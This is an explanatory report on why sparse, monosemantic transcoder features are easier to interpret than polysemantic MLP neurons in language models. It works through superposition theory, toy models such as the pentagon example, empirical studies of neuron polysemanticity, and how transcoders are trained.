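# Why sparse, monosemantic features are easier to interpret than dense, polysemantic MLP activations

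## What an MLP layer computes, and what sparse and monosemantic mean

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network produces its outputs by examining its activations and weights as well as its behaviour. In a language model's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, the obvious parts to examine are the neurons. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so seeing that one is active does not reveal which of those things it is responding to. A common remedy is to train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the layer's output using far more units, only a few of which are active at a time. Those units tend to respond to one thing each. Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether they are much better than the neurons, and whether they show how the original model works or only how the transcoder does.

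### From tokens to neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. At each token position it holds a vector, a list of numbers whose length ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Each layer applies a linear projection to the stream, computes a result from it, and adds that result back to the stream.

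An MLP layer applies the same weights to the vector at each position separately. Attention layers move information between positions, so an MLP layer can only use information about earlier words that attention has already added to that vector. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

Write x for the vector that enters the layer at one position. Leaving out constant offsets and the rescaling of x, the original form of the layer is

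h = σ(W_in x)

MLP(x) = W_out h

The matrix W_in has one row per neuron, and typically four times as many rows as x has entries. The nonlinearity σ acts on each number separately. The simplest choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Neuron i is the i-th coordinate of h, and the number h_i is its activation.

Multiplying a matrix by a vector is the same as adding up the matrix's columns, each scaled by one entry of the vector. With v_i for the i-th column of W_out, the output is therefore

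MLP(x) = h_1 v_1 + h_2 v_2 + … + h_n v_n

Geva and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call a neuron's row of W_in its key and its column v_i its value. The key determines how strongly the neuron fires on an input x, and the neuron adds its value, scaled by that strength, to the residual stream. Neurons are the natural first unit to study because the layer's output is a sum of one contribution per neuron, and a researcher can delete one contribution without changing the others.

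Most current models use a gated version, in which two projections of x multiply each other:

h = σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a single neuron computes h_i = σ(g_i) · u_i from two numbers. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared several such layers with the plain one. The extra matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the comparison fair. SwiGLU, where σ(z) is z times the logistic sigmoid of z, reached a held-out log-perplexity of 1.636, against 1.677 for ReLU (lower is better). Shazeer had no explanation for the gain. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

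Gating makes each neuron harder to interpret, although the layer's output is still a sum over neurons. Suppose g_i = 3. Then σ(g_i) is about 2.9, and the activation is about +5.7 if u_i = 2 but −5.7 if u_i = −2. The same neuron therefore adds a multiple of v_i to the stream on some tokens and subtracts one on others, and the architecture doesn't require the two cases to have the same meaning. For this reason, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, count every gated neuron as two units, one for each sign. For large g_i the activation is close to g_i · u_i, and they show that each unit then responds mainly to a single input direction, which is the sum of the neuron's two input vectors for the positive unit and their difference for the negative one.

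### Why the hidden coordinates are special

We can describe the vector h along any set of perpendicular axes, so we need a reason to single out the neuron axes.

The nonlinearity σ acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating the hidden space changes what an MLP layer computes. For example, if two ReLU neurons have pre-ReLU inputs (1, −1), the layer computes (1, 0). If we instead rotate the inputs by 45 degrees to (√2, 0), apply ReLU, which changes nothing, and rotate back, we get (1, −1). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call a set of axes like the neuron axes a privileged basis, meaning that some aspect of the architecture makes the things a network represents more likely to line up with them.

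The layer's output has no such basis. It goes into the residual stream, which every later layer reads through a matrix. If we rotate everything that any layer writes to the stream and build the reverse rotation into every matrix that reads from it, the model computes the same function in different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) did this to a trained 200-million-parameter model in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, and the loss barely changed. They had first modified the model's normalisation step so that rotation would not affect it.

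However, they also found that in ordinarily trained models, some stream coordinates carry extreme values that random axes would not show. In a typical layer of their model, this was true of 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates. They provisionally attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. The claim that the stream has no privileged basis therefore describes what the architecture requires, and training can still make particular coordinates differ from the rest.

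The distinction matters because some studies that compare neurons with learned units use the coordinates of the layer's output as their "neurons". In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that could carry subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Sets drawn from the hidden activations h were about a hundred times smaller than sets drawn from the layer's output. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains this difference. Here, a neuron is always a coordinate of h, so we can learn little about neurons from a test that uses output coordinates.

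A privileged basis encourages concepts to align with its axes but does not guarantee it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for these axes and stresses that concepts often fail to align with them. It attributes this to superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. In the 2021 work on transformer circuits, there seemed to be good theoretical reasons to expect readable neurons in language models, but most were hard to form any hypothesis about. The exceptions were some neurons early in the model that responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

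### Concepts, neurons and features

This report distinguishes between concepts, neurons, and features. A concept is a property of the input or the coming output that a person can describe and a model may represent, such as that the token is a day of the week or that the next verb should be plural. A neuron is a part of the model. A feature is one hidden unit of a trained transcoder or of a trained sparse autoencoder, which is an older, related method.

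The literature uses these terms more loosely, especially "feature". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), uses it for any structure in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept and influences behaviour connected with that concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three definitions and leans towards a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. By either definition, anything called a feature already matches a concept or a property of the input. On the narrow definition, a feature is just a trained unit with weights one can print out, and whether it matches any concept, or anything in the original model, remains to be shown.

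A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing its activation alters the model's behaviour with respect to both.

Either way, the definition is vague in two places. "Unrelated" is a human judgement. Most people would agree that a unit for dogs and wolves has one meaning and a unit for dogs and semicolons has two, but many cases fall in between. "Responds" is a bigger problem because it requires a cutoff. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the strongest activations of neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 4B were about as easy to tell apart from those of other units as transcoder activations were, but examples drawn from the neurons' whole range were noticeably harder to tell apart. A neuron can therefore count as monosemantic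 at a high cutoff but not at a low one, and much of the disagreement over neurons is about which cutoff is fair.

### Two kinds of sparsity

Running a model over some text and recording every activation gives a grid with a row for each token and a column for each unit. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) uses such a grid to compare neurons and features. The grid can be sparse in two ways. A unit's column is mostly zeros if the unit is active on few tokens, and a token's row is mostly zeros if few units are active on that token. The average number of units active per token is called L0.

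Neuroscientists speak of lifetime sparseness for the columns and population sparseness for the rows, a distinction that *No more meta-parameter tuning in unsupervised sparse feature learning* (2014) credits to Willmore and Tolhurst (2001). A formula from Vinje and Gallant, given in *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, measures either one. For n activations r,

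S = [1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)] / (1 − 1/n)

which is 0 when all the activations are equal and 1 when only one of them is above zero.

Both kinds of sparsity are distinct from having one meaning. The grid below is an invented example with four units, one for each combination of sparse or dense and one meaning or several. Its eight tokens come from the sentence "On Tuesday she flew to Paris" and a scrap of program code.

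| Token | A: days of the week | B: French cities; opening braces | C: English prose | D: prepositions; pronouns; travel; code | Units active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Tuesday | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| she | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| flew | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| to | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Paris | 0 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| = | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| { | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **Tokens active** | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | L0 = 2 |
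| **Lifetime sparseness S** | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.25 | |
| **Kind of unit** | sparse, monosemantic | sparse, polysemantic | dense, monosemantic | dense, polysemantic | |

Unit B scores 0.86, but an observer who sees it activate still can't tell whether it is responding to a French city or a brace. Unit C scores only 0.29, yet it has a clear, if not very informative, meaning. *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016) notes that lifetime sparsity is also commonly called "selectivity". That name can be confusing because a unit can be selective about tokens without being selective about concepts. Training can encourage sparsity directly because sparsity can be measured. The number of meanings a unit has can't be measured that way, so the hope behind sparse training is that making units sparse will also make them monosemantic.

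The two kinds of sparsity are linked on average. Both count the same non-zero cells, so the average L0 equals the sum of the units' firing rates (in the grid, 1/8 + 2/8 + 6/8 + 7/8 = 2). If a layer has 10,000 neurons and a researcher keeps the 50 strongest on each token, the average neuron is active on 0.5% of tokens. In a transcoder with 250,000 features and the same L0, the average feature is active on 0.02% of tokens. Much of the rarity of transcoder features therefore comes from how many there are. Firing rates can still vary widely between units, since a code can have a low L0 even when a handful of units fire on nearly every token and thousands never fire.

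### Two positions

Researchers can train two kinds of network to get features they can study instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features. A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so that it can stand in for the layer.

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) argue for training new units. They say that polysemanticity makes neurons hard to interpret directly, and that SAE features, though often interpretable, tend to combine a great many neurons, which makes it hard to follow a computation through the layer. Replacing the layer with a transcoder addresses both problems.

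Others argue that neurons are an adequate unit of analysis if they are read from the hidden activations and, in most versions of the argument, all but the strongest are set to zero. Ye and colleagues point out that an MLP layer, like an SAE, already breaks a vector into scaled components and adds them up, and that its components have the advantage of belonging to the model. Arora and colleagues add that a learned replacement is never exact and leaves an error that nobody can interpret.

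The two camps disagree on three questions. The first is which units are easier to explain, measured by how well a person or another model can predict where else a unit will be active from a short description or a few examples. The second is what transcoders find that neurons lack. Ye and colleagues report that most transcoder features have no close counterpart among the neurons. The transcoder may have recovered concepts that were spread across many neurons, or it may have created new units. Which is right depends on the third question, whether the model uses the features that people find readable. Training rewards a transcoder for matching the layer's output with few active features, and a feature can help with that and have a clear meaning without corresponding to any step in the original computation.

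## Why single neurons respond to several concepts

### Neurons with several meanings

Polysemantic neurons are easiest to recognise in image classifiers, because anyone can look at the pictures that excite a neuron and judge whether they have something in common. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into categories. They found a simple explanation for most of its neurons, though sometimes only after long study. One exception, neuron 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share some subtle visual property, Olah and colleagues also looked at images generated to excite the neuron. Those contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) give another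 example from a version of the same network, a neuron that responds to dog noses and metal poles.

Polysemantic neurons also make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between concepts, and its value doesn't show which of them matter.

Language models have neurons like this too. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer with one block and 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Another responds to base64 (binary data written as letters and digits), program code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

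Some concepts in the same model have no neuron of their own. One is Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens. Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the neurons' activations and found a feature that, when it fires strongly, fires almost only on Arabic script. Removing the feature's contribution makes the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, so the model uses information about the script. But when they searched the neurons, they found only one with any Arabic text among the 20 examples that activated it most strongly, and only one of those examples was Arabic. The neuron whose activity best matched the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

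In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied larger models, the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from the activations of at most k neurons. They first tested 21 compound terms such as "prime factors" and "social security", whose two words mean something different together than apart. Many single neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from other phrases that contained one of its words. On a wider sample of text, however, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. For example, one neuron in the smallest model fires on "prime factors" and on "International Coven".

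Several neurons together can identify a phrase even when no single neuron does. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all fire on "social security". Each also fires on other things, some of them more strongly, but the three have few of those other things in common. The sum of their activations therefore separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination observed.

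Other neurons in the same models look monosemantic. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons, mostly in middle layers, for French text, code in the Go programming language and US patent office documents. The Go neuron fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other languages with the same keyword. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the 70-million-parameter model's loss on French text by 8% and left other text nearly unaffected. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

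Estimates of how common each kind is depend heavily on the method used. Many studies inspect only the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly, which can hide polysemanticity. When Gurnee and colleagues ran the "prime factors" neuron over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on the same fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe". Anyone who saw only those 20 would have concluded that the neuron detects a piece of German. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because a neuron that seems to respond to two things may respond to one thing they haven't thought of. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect titles of research papers, but more than half of its activations were on section headings, so it detected titles in general.

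Polysemantic neurons are hard to count. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selects the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the highest activations on each class of a dataset, and counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is selected for more than one class. For positive and negative film reviews, the selections overlap by more than 60%. This is weak evidence, since two random selections of 30% would share about 30% of their neurons, and since all the texts are film reviews, a neuron for film vocabulary would count as polysemantic. Better evidence comes from an attempt to have GPT-4 describe each of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, which Chan cites in the post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*. Only 5,203 of the short descriptions, under 2%, accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. However, a description could also score poorly because the neuron has one meaning that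 is hard to put into words.

### How many neurons fire at once

In some models, only a small fraction of neurons are active on any given token, so constant activity cannot explain why those neurons have several meanings. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, measured activations in T5-Base, a Google language model whose MLP layers use ReLU, so that an inactive neuron is exactly zero. At random initialisation, about half of the activations were non-zero, as expected if inputs to the ReLU are equally likely to be positive or negative. After training, the average was 2.7%, or about 83 of the 3,072 neurons in each layer per token, and it ranged from 1.1% to 12.0% between layers.

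Li and colleagues also measured how often each neuron in the first layer was active. A few neurons were active on about half of the tokens, 93.5% of the layer's neurons were active on less than a tenth, and every neuron fired at least occasionally. Deeper and wider models had a smaller percentage of active neurons, though the absolute number rose in wider models.

These neurons are fairly sparse, both per token and per neuron, although nothing in the training objective required it. This sparsity doesn't necessarily mean that they have specific meanings. Li and colleagues trained an image model on random labels, so there was no relation between picture and label to learn, and still fewer than 10% of the activations in every layer were non-zero. They suspect that the sparsity comes from the dynamics of training, which push activations down early on, and sparsity with that origin tells us little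 about what a neuron responds to.

Neurons fire often compared with how rarely many concepts occur. A neuron that fires on 2.7% of tokens is active on about one token in 37. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of tokens in the data of Bricken and colleagues, or about one in 770, and it is a broad concept compared with "social security". These figures come from different models and datasets, so their exact ratio means little. Still, a neuron that is active this often must respond either to something common or to many rare things.

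Most current language models don't use ReLU, and for them the percentage of non-zero activations is useless as a measure of density. Smooth functions such as GELU and the SiLU inside SwiGLU approach zero for negative inputs but almost never equal it, so practically every neuron counts as active on every token. Li and colleagues replaced GELU with ReLU in their image model so that they could count zeros, and accuracy fell only from 47.78% to 47.58%. Without such a replacement, the measured density depends on the cutoff chosen for counting a neuron as active.

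In a gated layer, even small values of the nonlinearity can't be ignored. A gated neuron computes σ(g) · u, where σ is SiLU. When g = −1, σ(g) is about −0.27, so if u is 4, the activation is about −1.1, although the gate is nominally closed. SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so a neuron with a negative gate contributes little unless u is large, but the architecture doesn't keep u small. Calling gated neurons sparse therefore requires choosing how much activation to disregard and checking how much doing so harms the model.

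### More concepts than dimensions

Sparse neurons can still respond to several concepts, so we need to explain why training would produce such neurons. The best-known explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues showed can arise in a network small enough to analyse completely.

Take n concepts and let x_i say how strongly concept i is present in an input. Elhage and colleagues invented the data, so that the right answer is known: each x_i is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to compress these n numbers into m, with m smaller than n, and then recover them:

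h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written w_i, is the direction in the small space that represents concept i. To read concept i back, the network takes the dot product of h with the same w_i, adds a constant b_i and applies ReLU. Training minimises the squared error, with each concept weighted by its importance I_i:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

Without the ReLU, the loss comes down to a balance of two terms:

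Σ_i I_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_j · w_i)²

The first term is the loss from leaving concepts out, and it falls as more of them get a direction of length 1. The second is the loss from interference. If w_i and w_j are not at right angles, concept i changes the value read for concept j. At most m directions can all be at right angles to one another in m dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues find that the linear network never benefits from representing more than m concepts, so it keeps the m most important and drops the rest.

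ReLU changes the second term. On an input where a single concept is active at full strength, it becomes

Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(w_j · w_i + b_j)²

ReLU removes the error from a negative overlap by setting the false reading to zero. A negative bias b_j can also remove the error from a small positive overlap, but it weakens the true readings of concept j.

The smallest case has two concepts and one dimension. Let w_1 = 1 and w_2 = −1, so that h = x_1 − x_2. A positive h means concept 1 is present, and a negative h means concept 2 is. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works out when sharing the dimension produces fewer errors than giving it to one concept. Suppose each concept is independently either absent (0) or present (1), with probability p of being present. Sharing fails only when both are present, because then h = 0 and the network treats both as absent.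 These two errors occur with probability p², so the average is 2p². If the dimension represents only concept 1, the network misses concept 2 whenever it occurs, for an average of p errors. Sharing is therefore better when p is below one half, and much better for rare concepts. At p = 0.01, the average is 0.0002 errors with sharing and 0.01 without. This result depends on a nonlinear readout, since the best linear estimate of either concept from h explains only half of its variance, however rare the concepts are.

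Elhage and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they trained a network to represent five concepts of different importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were always active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and ignored the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a regular pentagon. For small cases, they also computed the exact loss of the competing arrangements and found that the best one changes abruptly as sparsity and importance vary.

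### The pentagon

In the pentagon, the five directions have length 1 and lie 72° apart, with w_1 along the horizontal axis. The overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so each direction overlaps its two neighbours by cos 72° = 0.309 and the other two by cos 144° = −0.809. Setting every b_i to −0.309 is just enough to bring the neighbours' outputs to zero.

If only concept 1 is active, with strength 1, its own reading is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. Its neighbours, 2 and 5, read 0.309 − 0.309 = 0. Concepts 3 and 4 read −0.809 − 0.309, which ReLU turns into 0. The network identifies the right concept and only understates its strength, which it could correct by making all the weights somewhat larger. Two active concepts give a less happy picture:

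| Active at strength 1 | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring concepts are active together, each strengthens the other's output, and the network recovers both correctly. When concepts 1 and 3 are active together, the network recovers neither and outputs concept 2, which is absent. No method of decoding h could distinguish these two cases, because w_1 + w_3 = 0.618 w_2, which is exactly the h that concept 2 would produce on its own at strength 0.618.

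How much this matters depends on how often concepts coincide. If each of the five concepts is active independently with probability 0.01, two or more are active on about 0.1% of inputs. If the probability is 0.3, this rises to about 47%. Half of the ten possible pairs are neighbours and do no harm, but at 0.3 the network would still be wrong far too often, and it does better to represent fewer concepts. Superposition is therefore practical when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is seldom present.

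Now look at the two coordinates of h instead of the five directions:

| Coordinate | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Concept 4 | Concept 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Vertical | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

The horizontal coordinate responds to all five concepts and the vertical one to four. A value of 0.31 on the horizontal axis could come from concept 2 or concept 5 at full strength, or from concept 1 at about a third of its strength. Rotating the axes can't give each concept its own axis, because there are five concept directions and only two axes.

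The toy network applies no nonlinearity to h, so its coordinates can be negative, whereas the output of a ReLU neuron in an MLP layer can't. A ReLU on both coordinates would erase concept 4, so a real layer would need another arrangement. But the counting argument still holds. If a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, and each concept activates at least one neuron, some neurons must respond to more than one concept. Gurnee and colleagues make this argument for phrases. There are far more common phrases than neurons in any layer, and phrases of a given length exclude one another, since only one can end at a given token. The pentagon fails when concepts occur together, which these phrases can't do, so they are nearly ideal candidates for sharing neurons.

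Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of this in the weights. An idealised construction that recovers many phrases from few dimensions needs large input weights and strongly negative biases, for the same reason that the pentagon needs b = −0.309. They found both together mainly in the first quarter of the layers, where the neurons for compound words are. This evidence is indirect, but it confirmed a prediction that could have been wrong.

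### How many concepts can share a layer

The pentagon represents five concepts in two dimensions, far fewer of each than in a language model, and it is always correct only if no more than one concept is active at a time. Larger spaces can hold many more concepts because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in m dimensions grows exponentially with m. Having room for these directions is not enough, however, since many small overlaps can add up when several concepts are active.

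*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how many concepts can be active at once and still be recovered. It uses the same network, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), with d dimensions and n concepts that are each either on or off. Recovery succeeds when the readings above zero belong to exactly the active concepts. If the active concepts are a random selection and the directions are well spread out, recovery succeeds with high probability for up to the order of d/log n active concepts. If it has to succeed for every possible selection, the limit falls to the order of √d.

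A small example shows the gap between those two results. For 50 concepts in 25 dimensions, spread as evenly as possible so that every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7, their formula guarantees recovery of any three active concepts. Recovery can fail with an unlucky choice of four, because interference can raise the reading for an inactive concept to 4/7 and lower the reading for an active one to 4/7, so no threshold separates them. Yet in the case they plot, the network recovers all six active concepts. Interference does the most damage when it all pushes a reading in the same direction, which is rare when the active concepts are chosen at random. The theorem for random selections assumes that concepts are independent, but in language certain concepts regularly occur together, which would make this kind of interference less rare.

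The logarithm explains how superposition could be so extensive. Going from ten thousand concepts to a hundred million only doubles log n, which halves the number that can be active at once. The layer could therefore represent a very large number of concepts, as long as few of them are active on the same token.

These theorems, like the toy model, are about storing concepts. An MLP layer also computes new ones, such as "social security" from "social" and "security". It is less settled whether training leads to superposition there as well. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs. Under squared error, the loss used in the toy model, the network handled half of the inputs and ignored the rest. It learned a shared code only when the loss penalized large errors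 more heavily, for example with the fourth power. Each input then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. Training can therefore find a shared code, but whether it does depends on the loss, and language models train on neither of these losses.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition across neurons implies polysemantic neurons, but polysemantic neurons are much weaker evidence of superposition. Chan complains that researchers often treat superposition and polysemanticity as the same thing.

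The simplest example of neurons responding to several concepts without superposition is a rotation. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts along perpendicular directions, each at 45° to the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the concepts don't interfere because their directions don't overlap, and rotating back by 45° gives one concept per axis. For this reason, Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition from Prieto and colleagues (2026) that depends on the concepts' directions and not on neurons. It requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover each concept to a stated accuracy.

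Chan argues that training may not undo such a rotation, even though a ReLU makes the neuron axes special, because training often ends at a solution that is good but not the best. If the two concepts are rare, mixing them is penalized only on the few inputs where both occur, and other pressures in training can easily outweigh that penalty. Sparsity of concepts, which makes superposition useful, therefore also weakens the pressure to keep concepts apart when there is room for all of them. Chan considers this one of the most likely alternatives to superposition.

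Random initialisation can also make neurons polysemantic. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied this in networks with at least as many neurons as concepts and called it incidental polysemanticity. As Shi and colleagues describe it, several concepts may by chance start out closest to the same neuron, and regularisation or noise that favours sparse activations then keeps them there. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports Lecomte and colleagues' mathematical result that a constant fraction of these collisions between concepts produces a polysemantic neuron. If 100 concepts each start out nearest to a random one of 100 neurons, about 26 neurons begin with two or more concepts. With 1,000 neurons, about five do. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) mentions a related possibility, that noise during training, such as dropout (the random deletion of activations),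 leads to redundant representations and through them to polysemantic neurons.

The loss used to train language models is another cause. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, that each determine a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the token correctly in that context, but the other three contexts leave three equally likely tokens, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires on both A and B, there are always two equally likely tokens, and the average loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. This is hard to call superposition, because there are no overlapping directions and nobody could recover the four contexts from one on-off signal.

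Bricken and colleagues came to this example after trying to build models without superposition by forcing activations to be sparse, even to the point where only one neuron could fire at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Of the alternatives, this one has the most direct experimental support, although that support comes from models built in an unusual way. The result also suggests that making neurons sparser is not enough to make them monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues note that a network trained to reproduce activations under squared error, such as their sparse autoencoder, need not have the same problem.

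Some neurons may appear polysemantic only because of the concepts the observer chose. To multiply two numbers x and y, a layer can use the identity xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4 and approximate each square with a few ReLU neurons. A researcher who tests x and y separately will find neurons that respond to both, but the natural quantities for this computation are x + y and x − y. Likewise, two concepts that nearly always occur together may share a neuron with little loss. Chan thinks such cases exist but doubts they explain the clearest examples, and it is hard to imagine a quantity that would combine Korean text with HTTP requests.

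Finally, a network may not represent concepts as directions. Black and colleagues took the activations for a picture of a cougar in one layer of InceptionV1 and multiplied them all by the same factor. The direction stayed the same, but at some scales the network's classification changed, for instance to cheetah. If direction alone determined the concept, scaling should have changed only the concept's strength. Mathematical proofs include more extreme schemes that store facts in something like the binary digits of a number, but Chan doubts that ordinary training produces them.

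According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained language model comes from superposition and how much from other causes. The "social security" neurons are among the best evidence for superposition, because the concept can be recovered from neurons that are individually ambiguous. However, a rotation would also spread a concept over several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues add that a probe that needs several neurons may have found a concept composed of simpler ones, as "living female footballer" might be the combination of three monosemantic neurons. Settling the question would require recovering more concepts from a layer than it has neurons, and 21 compound words are far too few. Chan still expects superposition to explain a substantial part of polysemanticity, which is plausible given how many things a language model has to represent.

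The cause of polysemanticity affects how a researcher should try to separate the concepts. If a layer held no more concepts than neurons, on perpendicular directions, a suitable rotation would separate them without adding units. Under superposition, the layer holds more concepts than neurons, so no rotation is sufficient. A description with one unit per concept needs more units than the layer has neurons, and a nonlinear rule to decide which few are active on a given token. It may not need a unit for everything the model could have represented, though. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats each concept as receiving between none and all of one dimension, from a fixed total. When five concepts share two dimensions in a pentagon, each receives two fifths of a dimension. In the paper's toy model, many concepts receive either a full dimension or nothing, depending on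 how much each reduces the loss. A layer that divides its capacity this way would have some monosemantic neurons alongside its shared ones, as the Pythia models appear to.

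## How a transcoder rewrites an MLP layer as sparse features

A transcoder has the extra units needed to separate concepts in superposition, and a rule that keeps most of these units at zero on any one token. Researchers train it after the language model has been trained, and leave the model's weights unchanged. Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to study transcoders in detail, though others had suggested the idea, and later versions keep most of their design.

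### Architecture and training

For an input x to the MLP layer, the transcoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

These are the equations of a plain MLP layer, with the constant offsets written out. Row i of W_enc is the encoder vector e_i of feature i, and column i of W_dec is its decoder vector d_i. The feature's activation z_i is e_i · x plus a constant, or zero if that sum is negative. The output is z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … plus a constant vector, so a feature's encoder and decoder vectors correspond to a neuron's key and value.

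To train the transcoder, researchers run text through the model, record the layer's input and output at every token, and adjust the transcoder's weights to minimise

L = |MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ (z_1 + z_2 + …)

The first term is the squared error between the transcoder's output and the MLP layer's output. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the feature activations, and λ sets how much error to accept in exchange for smaller activations.

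Dunefsky and colleagues used 32 times as many features as x has entries. For Pythia-410M, x has 1,024 entries, so the transcoders had 32,768 features, about eight times the number of neurons in the layer. One of these transcoders had an L0 of 44, so the average feature was active on 0.13% of tokens. Training took between half an hour and three and a half hours on one GPU, depending on the model.

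### What width, sparsity and the target contribute

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes transcoders as trained to be both sparse and monosemantic. The loss has no term for how many meanings a feature has, so monosemantic features have to result from the combination of width, sparsity and the training target.

Suppose again that a unit fires on both French cities and opening braces, and that the MLP layer adds a vector p to the residual stream on French cities and a different vector q on braces. A single transcoder feature has only one decoder vector, so it writes in the same direction in both cases. This leaves an error unless a second feature activates to correct it, which increases the sparsity penalty. Two separate features, one writing p and the other q, remove the error, and because cities and braces don't occur on the same token, only one of the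 two is active at a time.

This argument needs all three ingredients. Without the sparsity penalty, the transcoder of a ReLU layer could copy every neuron exactly, leave its other features at zero, and have no error. The copies would be as polysemantic as the original neurons. Without the extra width, there may be no free unit for the second feature. If the layer represents more concepts than the transcoder has features, some concepts must share a feature or be left out, however strong the penalty is.

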